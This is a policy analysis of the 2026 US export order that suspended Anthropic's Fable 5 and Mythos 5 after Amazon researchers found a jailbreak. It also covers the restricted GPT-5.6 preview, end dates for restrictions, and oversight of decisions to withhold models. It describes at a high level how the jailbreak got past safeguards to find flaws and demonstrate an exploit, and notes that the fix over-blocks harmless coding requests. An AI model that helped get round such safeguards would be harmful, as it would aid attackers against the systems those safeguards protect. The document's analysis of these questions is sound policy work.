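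Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. Amazon and the government also had the report, so either could have caught a false claim. But Anthropic did not publish the instructions it gave the models, the number of attempts or the answers. Nobody independent is publicly known to have repeated the tests. Outsiders could hardly have done so in June, because they didn't have the report and Fable 5 was offline. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even before the order, several independent testers could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

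Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, provided the closest thing to an outside check when she read the report at Anthropic's request. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*, she told TechCrunch that other models can find the flaws described in the report. Willison (2026) quotes a passage from The Atlantic in which she says Anthropic isn't paying her. Her judgment is valuable, but she has not described running the tests herself.

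More than 40 security specialists wrote in an open letter that GPT-5.5, other Claude models and Chinese models could replicate what Fable had done (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). According to Moussouris, her colleagues who signed hadn't read the report. They were presumably relying on their general experience with these models.

A better-documented test would also include a count of false alarms. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes an earlier experiment with flaws that Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. Every model flagged a vulnerable piece of the FreeBSD operating system, but most also flagged the repaired version. A model that flags all code as vulnerable will catch every flaw in a report like Amazon's. That report is also a fairly easy test because, according to Moussouris, some of the flaws were already public and the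 researchers had planted others. False alarms matter less for the demonstration, because anyone can run the code and see whether it works.

Safeguards could also affect the comparison. Anthropic said in its 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass, but it did not say the same about the demonstration. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit in OpenAI's example with React, so it's unclear whether an ordinary customer could have got the demonstration from it. Kimi K2.7 is a stronger comparison for the government's purposes, because the Commerce Department can't make a Chinese company withdraw a model.

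The tests do not show what else the jailbreak could have done. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so a bypass that went further might have unlocked skills that no other public model had. Anthropic says this one unlocked none. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the open letter, told Axios that Fable, unlike Mythos, could not search the entire Linux kernel for flaws, and that Amazon had not claimed otherwise. But Amazon's researchers had worked on Fable for only a few days. The published evidence supports the claim that their results added little risk, but it is weaker evidence about what a more determined attacker would have found.

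### The government's case

Lutnick explained very little in his first letter. He cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models, according to a Reuters report relayed in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). He didn't mention the jailbreak or any evidence.

David Sacks, the White House adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the administration then acted reluctantly, as reported in Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access.

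On this account, the government had an early warning about an unusually powerful model and had to decide before it knew how far the jailbreak went. If the danger was real, waiting would give attackers time to use the model, while an unnecessary suspension would temporarily take a three-day-old product away from customers. That is a fair argument for a short suspension, but it weakens with each day that the government has the report and can consult the company's engineers, and Fable stayed offline for more than two weeks.

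The government may also have had classified information. Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but couldn't establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in their conversations. Classified evidence can be sound, but outsiders can't give it much weight until someone they trust has seen it.

A dispute over the Glasswing partners better explains why the order also covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable doesn't explain it, because Mythos 5's vetted users had fewer safeguards by design. According to a Washington Post story cited by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. Other reports named SK Telecom, which denied any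 such link. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

That is a more serious reason to restrict Mythos 5 than the jailbreak. But the obvious remedy was to end the company's access, and a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his letter and the new ones, and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

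Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to add as much as $20 billion, according to GeekWire. It stood to lose money if the government acted, so its warning deserves more credit than a pure competitor's would. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking capabilities of all frontier models, including other companies'. But its investment also means it isn't an independent judge when Anthropic cites Amazon's help in reviewing the report.

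### The Pentagon dispute and the political reading

Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months before Fable came out. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. In March, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. The label barred military contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. No American business had received this label before, and Anthropic challenged it in court.

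Sacks, who had separately accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to win regulation that suited it, denied that the June order had anything to do with the Pentagon dispute. But President Trump approved the order himself, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, and the government had already used a national security power against Anthropic that year. In Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, Stamos said officials may have overreacted to something they didn't fully understand, or may have wanted an excuse to punish a company they disliked.

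The quick withdrawal is the best evidence that the order wasn't meant as punishment. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so a hostile government could have done it great harm by leaving the order in place through the summer. The government also left Anthropic's other models alone. In the same month, OpenAI, which had no comparable feud with the administration, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

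The withdrawal is much weaker evidence that the government didn't want leverage over Anthropic. Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and computing capacity. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave Anthropic's commitments as a reason for lifting the controls, including one to work with the government on how it releases future models. Once it had these promises, a government that wanted a say over Anthropic's releases could withdraw the order without giving up that aim, but so could a government that only wanted safer models, since early testing helps with that too.

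Lutnick wrote publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean safety or obedience. Kessler told Congress more plainly that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. Revenge therefore looks unlikely as the main motive, but fear of the model and a wish for leverage could both have played a part.

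### Scoring the jailbreak

Anthropic and the government argued about whether the jailbreak was serious without a common way to measure seriousness. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has since started to draft a severity score with four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
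- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else can find or obtain the technique.

The score could help with proportionality, because a government could reserve a recall for severe jailbreaks and give a developer time to fix minor ones. The June case would score roughly as follows on Anthropic's evidence, compared with what the government feared:

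| Criterion | On Anthropic's evidence | If the jailbreak had reached Mythos-level skills |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low, because weaker models did the same | High |
| Breadth | Low, with some flaws found and one demonstration | High |
| Ease of weaponization | Low, because a person still had to build the attack | Higher, because Mythos can build attacks itself |
| Discoverability | Low while the report was private, high once the press described the technique | The same |

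Most of the disagreement is about capability gain. If the gain was low, the other scores hardly matter, because an attacker who learns an easy, well-known trick for getting what Haiku already offers is no more dangerous than before.

How the four scores are combined therefore matters, and Anthropic's proposal leaves this open. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 3, and the June jailbreak gets 0 for capability gain, 1 each for breadth and ease, and 3 for discoverability after the press coverage. Adding the scores gives 5 out of 12, which looks like a moderate danger, while multiplying them gives 0. Multiplication fits marginal risk better here, but it also means that one mistaken zero would give a serious jailbreak a total score of 0.

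The companies drafting the score also sell AI models or access to them, so they have an interest in low scores. An outside body would have to assign the scores, or at least check them, before a government could rely on them. The score also doesn't measure the harm a restriction does, such as a hospital losing its best tool for finding flaws. A proportionate decision has to count that harm too.

### The order on the five features

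The Commerce Department published no criteria for the order. Stamos contrasted this with the Federal Aviation Administration's power to ground a Boeing aircraft, where Boeing knows which rule applies and what it must fix. Anthropic had no written standard to meet. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what the standard was, what evidence he had, whether other public models had the same abilities, and what would end the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

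The order was much broader than the jailbreak required. British hospitals, companies and researchers lost access to Fable 5, according to a British member of parliament whom Nolan cites, even though Britain is a close American ally. The cutoff was so broad partly because Anthropic could not check users' nationality, which the government may not have expected. But even as written, the order covered every foreigner and every use of the models, including work unrelated to hacking.

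The government had less exclusive options. Fable 5 already passed suspicious security requests to Opus 4.8, so the government could have asked Anthropic to send all security requests there until it fixed the problem. Anthropic eventually fixed it with a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often, as Moussouris had predicted any such fix would. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix or pause the model, Anthropic shares the blame for the broader order because it turned down a narrower remedy.

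The order received almost no independent review. CAISI belongs to the same department as BIS, and Kessler confirmed that BIS had not consulted other departments through the usual process for licences, and said it didn't have to. The members of Congress had written that the law on emerging technologies requires an interagency process and public notice. They asked whether the department had complied and, if not, what authority it had to bypass that process. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, and Congress questioned Kessler in July, but by then Fable 5 was available again.

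The order applied to one developer. Officials told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration first. That could be a fair rule if it applied to everyone. But AISI had measured only a modest gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, and the government didn't publish its threshold. The government also judged Fable by what the underlying model could do, while Anthropic judged it by what the jailbreak let people do. By Anthropic's standard, several public models should have faced the same order.

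The first letter set no end date for the order and no condition for lifting it. The government lifted the order quickly, but Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic breaks its commitments or "circumstances change". Anthropic can't know which circumstances he means, so it can't be sure that keeping its commitments will be enough to prevent this.

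## The GPT-5.6 preview and time limits on restrictions

While Fable 5 was offline in June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave the model to selected partners on 26 June, promised a wider release within weeks, and released it to the public on 9 July. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced that date in advance. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June sets a limit in days, but that limit applies to an earlier stage of a release.

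### What the June order provides

Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that reaches a classified threshold on this test becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, and the government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate". The test covers only hacking, so being unusually good at designing dangerous microbes would not qualify a model.

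In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

1. ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model,
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

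This part of the order does not authorise the government to require a licence for a new model. The order also gives no one a right enforceable against the government in court.

Fortune (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before a "broader release". The order specifies that the period ends when the developer gives the model to its trusted partners. The order therefore limits the government's head start over those partners, but not how long the public then has to wait.

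The order also doesn't cover what happens if officials find a serious danger on the last day, or haven't finished testing by then. Since the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can presumably release the model anyway. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules, and says the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

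### Thirteen days of limited access

By late June, OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners.

The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, according to The Decoder, which cites a report by The Information. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". He hoped for a broader release a "couple of weeks later". Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, also discussed the model with Altman on 24 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration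 asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

OpenAI described this more mildly in its public post, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, which said the company was starting, at the government's request, with partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Readers could not tell from the post that officials could turn a customer down, and OpenAI didn't name the partners.

In the same post, OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from developers, companies, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It said it had agreed to the process because it thought this was the best way to get to a broad release within weeks. Altman wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral.

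OpenAI itself chooses who may use its hacking models, so Altman was objecting to the government making that choice. He has a point, because a firm that OpenAI turns away can still apply to Anthropic, but a government that vets every developer's partners could shut the firm out of all the leading models. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales while a model is on hold.

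The danger was real but hard to measure. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models in the series, was below its Critical level for hacking. Sol found flaws in the code of two web browsers but didn't turn them into a complete working attack on its own. On one test of writing exploits, it was competitive with Mythos Preview. One reason OpenAI gave for a phased release was that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model.

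The case for holding back Terra, the middle model, was weaker. OpenAI described it as competitive with GPT-5.5, which had been public since April. That comparison may not hold for hacking, where all three new models improved with more time to reason. If it does hold, delaying Terra prevented very little harm.

OpenAI had said the government supported its plan for a wider release unless the extra testing raised concerns. Under those terms, officials had to object if they wanted the restriction to continue, but in practice OpenAI could hardly have ignored an objection two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline. OpenAI's post didn't name any test that GPT-5.6 had to pass, so outsiders couldn't have predicted the release or checked whether it was justified. Still, the preview lasted about as long as Altman had told his staff it would.

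### Dates, conditions and re-reviews

A sunset term can be a fixed date, a condition, or a duty to review the restriction. In practice, these differ mainly in who has to act for the restriction to continue.

A restriction with a fixed end date ends on that date unless the restrictor acts to extend it, and outsiders can tell whether it has ended without inside information. But the date may arrive while the danger remains. Suppose the NSA discovers on day 29 that a model can break into most banks. The June order contains no procedure for an extension, so officials would have to persuade the developer to wait or find some other legal power, as they did with export controls that month. A short emergency extension, with written reasons, would be less drastic.

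A restriction that ends when a condition is met follows the danger more closely than one that ends on a set date. For example, a developer might promise to release a model once its safeguards block 99% of the attacks in an agreed test. The restriction continues until someone shows that the safeguards have passed, so it matters a great deal who runs the test. If only the developer can certify the result, outsiders have little more than a promise that it will decide later.

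OpenAI's Astra has a condition of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, said that the model's advanced hacking skills would be limited to a small group of testers and that access through Daybreak Blue would follow, but gave no date. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". At the end of November, Daybreak Blue alone did not loosen Astra's safeguards. OpenAI may have found good reasons to wait, but an outsider can't tell whether the calibration is still wrong or the plan has changed.

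Mandatory re-review requires someone to review a restriction at set intervals, but the restriction stays in place if the review is late or its result is unclear. If OpenAI had forgotten its promise to revisit GPT-2 after six months, for example, the model would have stayed withheld. A stricter version ends the restriction unless the reviewer renews it.

Even the stricter version can turn into routine renewal. If Lutnick's order against Anthropic had lapsed every 30 days, he could have signed the same page each month. Renewal is a stronger check if it requires new evidence. Lutnick might then have had to show each month that other public models still couldn't do what the jailbreak allowed. It also helps if someone other than the original decision-maker has to agree.

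The default matters partly because an open-ended restriction can outlast its reason even if nobody wants to use it for control, since officials change jobs and companies have other priorities. The default also determines who has to act, and the restrictor usually has the evidence. A hospital without access to a model can't prove that the model has become safe to share, but the developer can test it.

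If a restriction ends by default, a missed deadline could give attackers a dangerous tool. For the most dangerous capabilities, it may be wiser to let the restriction continue briefly after a missed review and require the restrictor to announce publicly that it missed the deadline.

The other restrictions had few end points that outsiders could check:

| Restriction | Stated date or condition for its end |
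|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Discussion of the strategy after six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | New safeguards for models of its class |
| Daybreak Blue and Red | None; wider access as verification and monitoring improve |
| Fable 5's limit on AI development | None |
| Anthropic's limit on its own researchers | 14 days after training |
| Anthropic's ownership rule | None |
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Until further notice" |
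| Astra's advanced hacking skills | OpenAI's confidence in "the right calibration" |

Of the restrictions in the table, only Anthropic's limit on its own researchers ends on a set date without a further decision. It is also the only one that applies to the developer's own staff.

A missing end date still doesn't reliably show how long a restriction will last. The government withdrew its export order after 18 days, while Anthropic's ownership rule is more than a year old. An end date mostly helps the people waiting for access, who can plan around it and complain if the restriction outlasts it.

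### The framework after July

In early July, the government was negotiating with AI companies over benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, according to The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The White House said it had finished the framework by the August deadline, but wouldn't publish it.

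Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the June order classifies the hacking test and its threshold but not the framework. A White House official replied that the government doesn't have to broadcast everything that is unclassified.

People briefed on the framework described parts of it to the press. It covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps) that are state of the art and pose national security risks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it does not clearly define either of those terms. During the 30 days, the model has to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. It was unclear which trusted partners would get early access, or whether they could include foreign governments.

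The government did review at least one major model after that. In August, OpenAI slowed the development of Astra under its own safety rules and voluntarily told the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman later confirmed that officials had reviewed Astra before its release. He called the process voluntary and added, "But we of course did it". It is unclear from the interview whether the NSA had designated Astra a covered model and how many of the 30 days officials used. The White House's hold on British testing in late September followed the sequence in the June order, which put the US government first and other partners afterwards.

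Policy then moved towards what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page voluntary accord on internal controls and audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. Trump also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", which is due to report in early February 2027 on the risks and opportunities of AI.

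On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on dates for the accord. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines don't limit how long a company or the government may withhold a model.

It is hard to tell whether the June framework itself changed during the autumn, because officials can revise an unpublished document without anyone outside the process noticing.

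### The order and the preview on the five features

The government published the June order but not the rules that developers need most. The government has a good reason to classify the hacking test, because a developer that knew the details could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't explain why the government also withholds the rules on confidentiality and early access.

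Semafor's *View* offers two explanations for the secrecy. The first is that there is little to hide, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The second is that the framework mainly gives the US government a head start, which could help with both cyberattacks and defence and which the government would want to keep private anyway. The second explanation is plausible, but if it is correct, the control reading is partly right, because early access would be meant to give the government an advantage over everyone else as well as to serve safety.

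Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework by early September. A coalition of groups from the left and right also wanted the government to publish the framework, but it was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

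The order does better on proportionality. It covers only hacking, caps the government's early access at 30 days and does not apply to weaker models. The GPT-5.6 preview was short but broader, since it withheld three models of different strengths from the public for all uses.

Independent review is weak. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists interprets the order as letting the NSA's director both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. The NSA also uses frontier models, so it gains from seeing them early. No independent party is known to have reviewed the choice of GPT-5.6 partners.

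On equal treatment, the largest companies have an advantage because they know the rules. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left out open-source developers when they presented the framework. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in. Some of these omissions may be harmless, because a company with a weak model has little to submit. Leaving out open models is harder to explain on safety grounds, because nobody can recall their weights after release, so a review beforehand is the last chance to catch a danger.

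The government also treated OpenAI and Anthropic differently in June, making a request of OpenAI and issuing a binding order to Anthropic. A request was easier for OpenAI to grant because it had not yet released its model, but the government published no rule explaining the difference.

The sunset terms are incomplete, because only the government's head start has a time limit. The order itself has no expiry date.

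## Who reviews a decision to withhold a model

If a developer wrongly refuses a company access to a frontier model, the company can usually complain only to the developer. Several outside bodies examine frontier models, but governments and companies set them up mainly to assess whether a model is too dangerous to release. None has a clear duty to assess whether a restriction is too broad.

A similar gap exists when the government imposes the restriction. During the suspension of Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that Washington could now stop a model but had no clear answer on who should make that decision, what evidence should trigger it, or how the public would know it was justified.

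### The reviewers that exist or are promised

| Reviewer | Who appoints or pays it | What it may see | Whom it can bind | Role when a developer refuses access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety committees and trusts | The company or its trustees | Company records | The company | No procedure for outsiders |
| CAISI | US Commerce Department | What developers agree to show | Nobody | No formal role |
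| AISI | British government | What developers agree to show | Nobody | No formal role |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Developers | Can't order access |
| Embedded evaluators | The company chooses whom to admit | Internal systems, with limits | Nobody | Not part of the promise |
| Auditor in the White House accord | The company | The company's safety controls | Nobody | Not part of the accord |

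OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can delay a release until the company addresses safety concerns. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose a majority of the company's board, and its trustees own no shares in Anthropic. A board can look into anything its company does, so either company could ask its directors to hear appeals against decisions to withhold a model. Outsiders currently have no right to appeal, and directors responsible for the company's success may be reluctant to help a competitor.

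The government testers, CAISI and AISI, can't order anyone to release or withhold a model, but their evidence can help others judge a restriction. CAISI's praise for Fable 5's original safeguards, as Anthropic reported it, counts against the suspension, but CAISI had no authority to lift the order.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers. It is part of the European Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules on models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough, or it needs to investigate an EU-wide risk, it can test the model itself under Article 92 and appoint independent experts to help. It can then require better safeguards, or restrict or recall the model.

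All of these measures make a model safer or less available, so an official who concluded that a developer had been too cautious would have no suitable measure to order. A company that builds products on a model may complain that the developer has broken the Act, but refusing a customer doesn't by itself break it.

American state laws rely more on what developers promise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among measures that focus on developers adopting and publishing safety frameworks. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework, but would object to a needless restriction only if the company had promised not to impose one. An auditor would have had little to examine in April, because Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview at its own discretion, not under its Responsible Scaling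 Policy.

The White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness. Each company promises four layers, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a control that turns away every small security firm could pass if that is what the company intended.

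Embedded evaluators could learn more. Amodei promised them in September because, however long Anthropic's reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with an employee's access could read the internal discussion of a refusal and see whether anyone had mentioned the applicant's poor security, or only its market share. No other reviewer is as well placed to detect a pretext. But so far the companies want evaluators to look for dangers in the models, and have held back some of the access they promised.

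A foreign government that is denied access to a model may not know whose decision to challenge. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that, because the federal framework is secret, it is unclear whether developers in it may share models with other governments. When a developer refuses access, the US government may have made the decision.

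Courts can review some decisions to withhold a model. A customer denied access can sue if the refusal broke a contract or competition law, and a developer can challenge a government order. Both routes are slow, and US law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agency actions.

### Amodei's proposal to block dangerous models

On 30 November, Amodei published what he called "an early outline" of possible legislation. It would give the government a power to block models that it currently has to improvise from export law. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column, summarises the plan in detail. The parts about testing and blocking would work roughly like this:

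1. Before a developer trains a new frontier model or uses it internally, it assesses the risks. It shares sensitive material with evaluators or regulators and doesn't necessarily publish it.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test the model for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and other areas of national security. They also test how well the company protects its weights.
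3. If the risk is unacceptable, the government can block the release and also the model's training or internal use. It has to follow a defined administrative process.
4. A qualified agency, for which Amodei suggests CAISI, sets capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements. It can block a model that passes a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if no disaster is imminent.

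Under Amodei's plan, the government could block a developer from using a model internally as well as from releasing it. The power over internal use matters most to people worried about exclusive control, because if the government could only block releases, a developer might still keep a dangerous model for its own staff.

A government could also use a power this broad to punish a company, so the administrative process matters. Amodei argued for mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June, two days before the government suspended Fable 5. In that version, he limited the blocking power to four kinds of risk and wanted guarantees against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), a Greek trade press report.

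Anthropic circulated a bill in October with a more specific process, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, which relays a report by Politico. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically check the developer and its models. If they found a sufficiently grave danger, they would have to report it within 72 hours. The department would then take the evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to halt the release. No other part of the government could do so.

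The danger would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control over a model. It would also have to threaten either $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of at least 50 people, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

This bill would provide real review of a restriction, because the government would have to prove its case to a judge outside the executive branch. If the June order had gone through this process, Lutnick would have had to show a judge what the jailbreak could do. But the bill covers only restrictions that the government wants to impose, so a customer that Anthropic itself turned away would have no more rights than before.

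The October bill is also narrower than the November essay. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, says the bill is the only federal one Anthropic has supported. It would override certain state laws and let the government block a model only to prevent imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now wants states to be mostly free to set stricter rules and the government to be able to act before the harm is imminent. Anthropic has defended the bill as the framework it has advocated since June.

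Bullock liked the essay but predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong safety laws. He suggests writing the bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports that bill. This is a good test, and it may come soon because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

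### Would the proposal protect incumbents?

Critics say Anthropic wants rules its competitors will find harder to meet. In August, David Sacks compared Amodei's idea of federal oversight to a "DMV for AI", a reference to American motor vehicle offices, which are known for their queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval, that China would win, and that the result would be "pure regulatory capture", with the regulated companies steering the regulator (Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026)).

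The HotAir column adds that the outside auditors would come from an AI safety movement with close ties to Anthropic. It gives little evidence for its more personal allegations. But AI safety is a small field in which people move between developers and evaluators, so a law that relies on licensed evaluators would need strict rules on conflicts of interest.

Amodei replies that the rules Anthropic has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". If so, Anthropic would bear the costs itself, while most start-ups would be spared. A newcomer would bear them only once it had a frontier model, but it would then have to pay for the same tests with less revenue.

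The strength of this reply depends on which models the law covers. A critic quoted in the same column says that Anthropic's sample legislation counts any model trained with at least 10^25 computing operations as a frontier model. California and New York use 10^26, and the critic puts today's frontier at about 10^27. If these figures are right, the bill would cover models trained with 1% of the computing used for the leading ones, including many made by companies that are not at the frontier. Congress could easily fix this by raising the threshold. If Anthropic resisted that change, the charge of protecting incumbents would become much more convincing.

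Other critics fear that the proposal is too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody knows how to determine reliably what a model might do in future, so companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". thezvi supports mandatory audits but also doubts they will be strong enough to be effective. Amodei answers in part that compliance should not protect a company from being sued. The two criticisms are compatible, since a test could be expensive enough to deter a newcomer and still miss the danger.

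The proposal, as summarised, offers no help to an applicant that a developer has refused. The government could stop a developer from releasing a model but could not make the developer widen access. Anthropic comes closest to addressing this in its June framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that government and industry develop safeguards together "so that cyber capabilities can be shared broadly". That aim is sensible, but it gives no one a way to complain if a developer has good safeguards and still doesn't share.

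### What a review of withholding would need

A developer generally has no duty to sell to everyone, so a reviewer shouldn't hear every refused customer's complaint. It could review only refusals that the developer defends on safety or security grounds. Some developers would then relabel their refusals as commercial. That would still be useful, because the public would no longer mistake a business decision for a safety measure, and competition authorities would know which refusals to examine.

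Applicants should be able to request a review when a developer refuses them access, and developers should be able to request one when a government restricts them. Groups should also have this right, because a single clinic has little reason to contest one refusal, and when a developer picks its users privately, the organisations it passes over have no refusal to appeal. In June, critics of the Fable order could not request a review and resorted to an open letter.

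The reviewer needs the test results, including the exact instructions and the number of attempts, as well as the developer's record of how it treated similar applicants. The reviewer's access should not depend on an invitation from one of the parties, as Katie Moussouris's did when she read Amazon's report.

The reviewer should have a deadline. A month might be reasonable for an ordinary refusal, but the reviewer should answer within days when a government takes away a model that people already use.

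The published reasons for a refusal can be short. An applicant mainly needs to know which requirement it failed and what would change the decision. Publishing the reasons also lets other applicants correct the same problem before they apply.

The reviewer should normally send the decision back to the developer and name a less exclusive way to deal with the danger, such as a scanner like Claude Security. It should order access only if the developer can't give a reason related to the risk. If it does order access, it should also protect the developer from liability for what the customer does, as Congress did for brand-name drug makers in the CREATES Act.

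In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, Anthropic could have asked for a review on the evening of 12 June. The reviewer would have taken Amazon's report and run the same tasks on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, adding repaired code to catch false alarms. If the other models had matched Fable, the reviewer could have proposed sending security requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 while Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, and customers could have kept using Fable for everything else. If they hadn't, the government's order would have had public support from a reviewer with nothing to gain from it.

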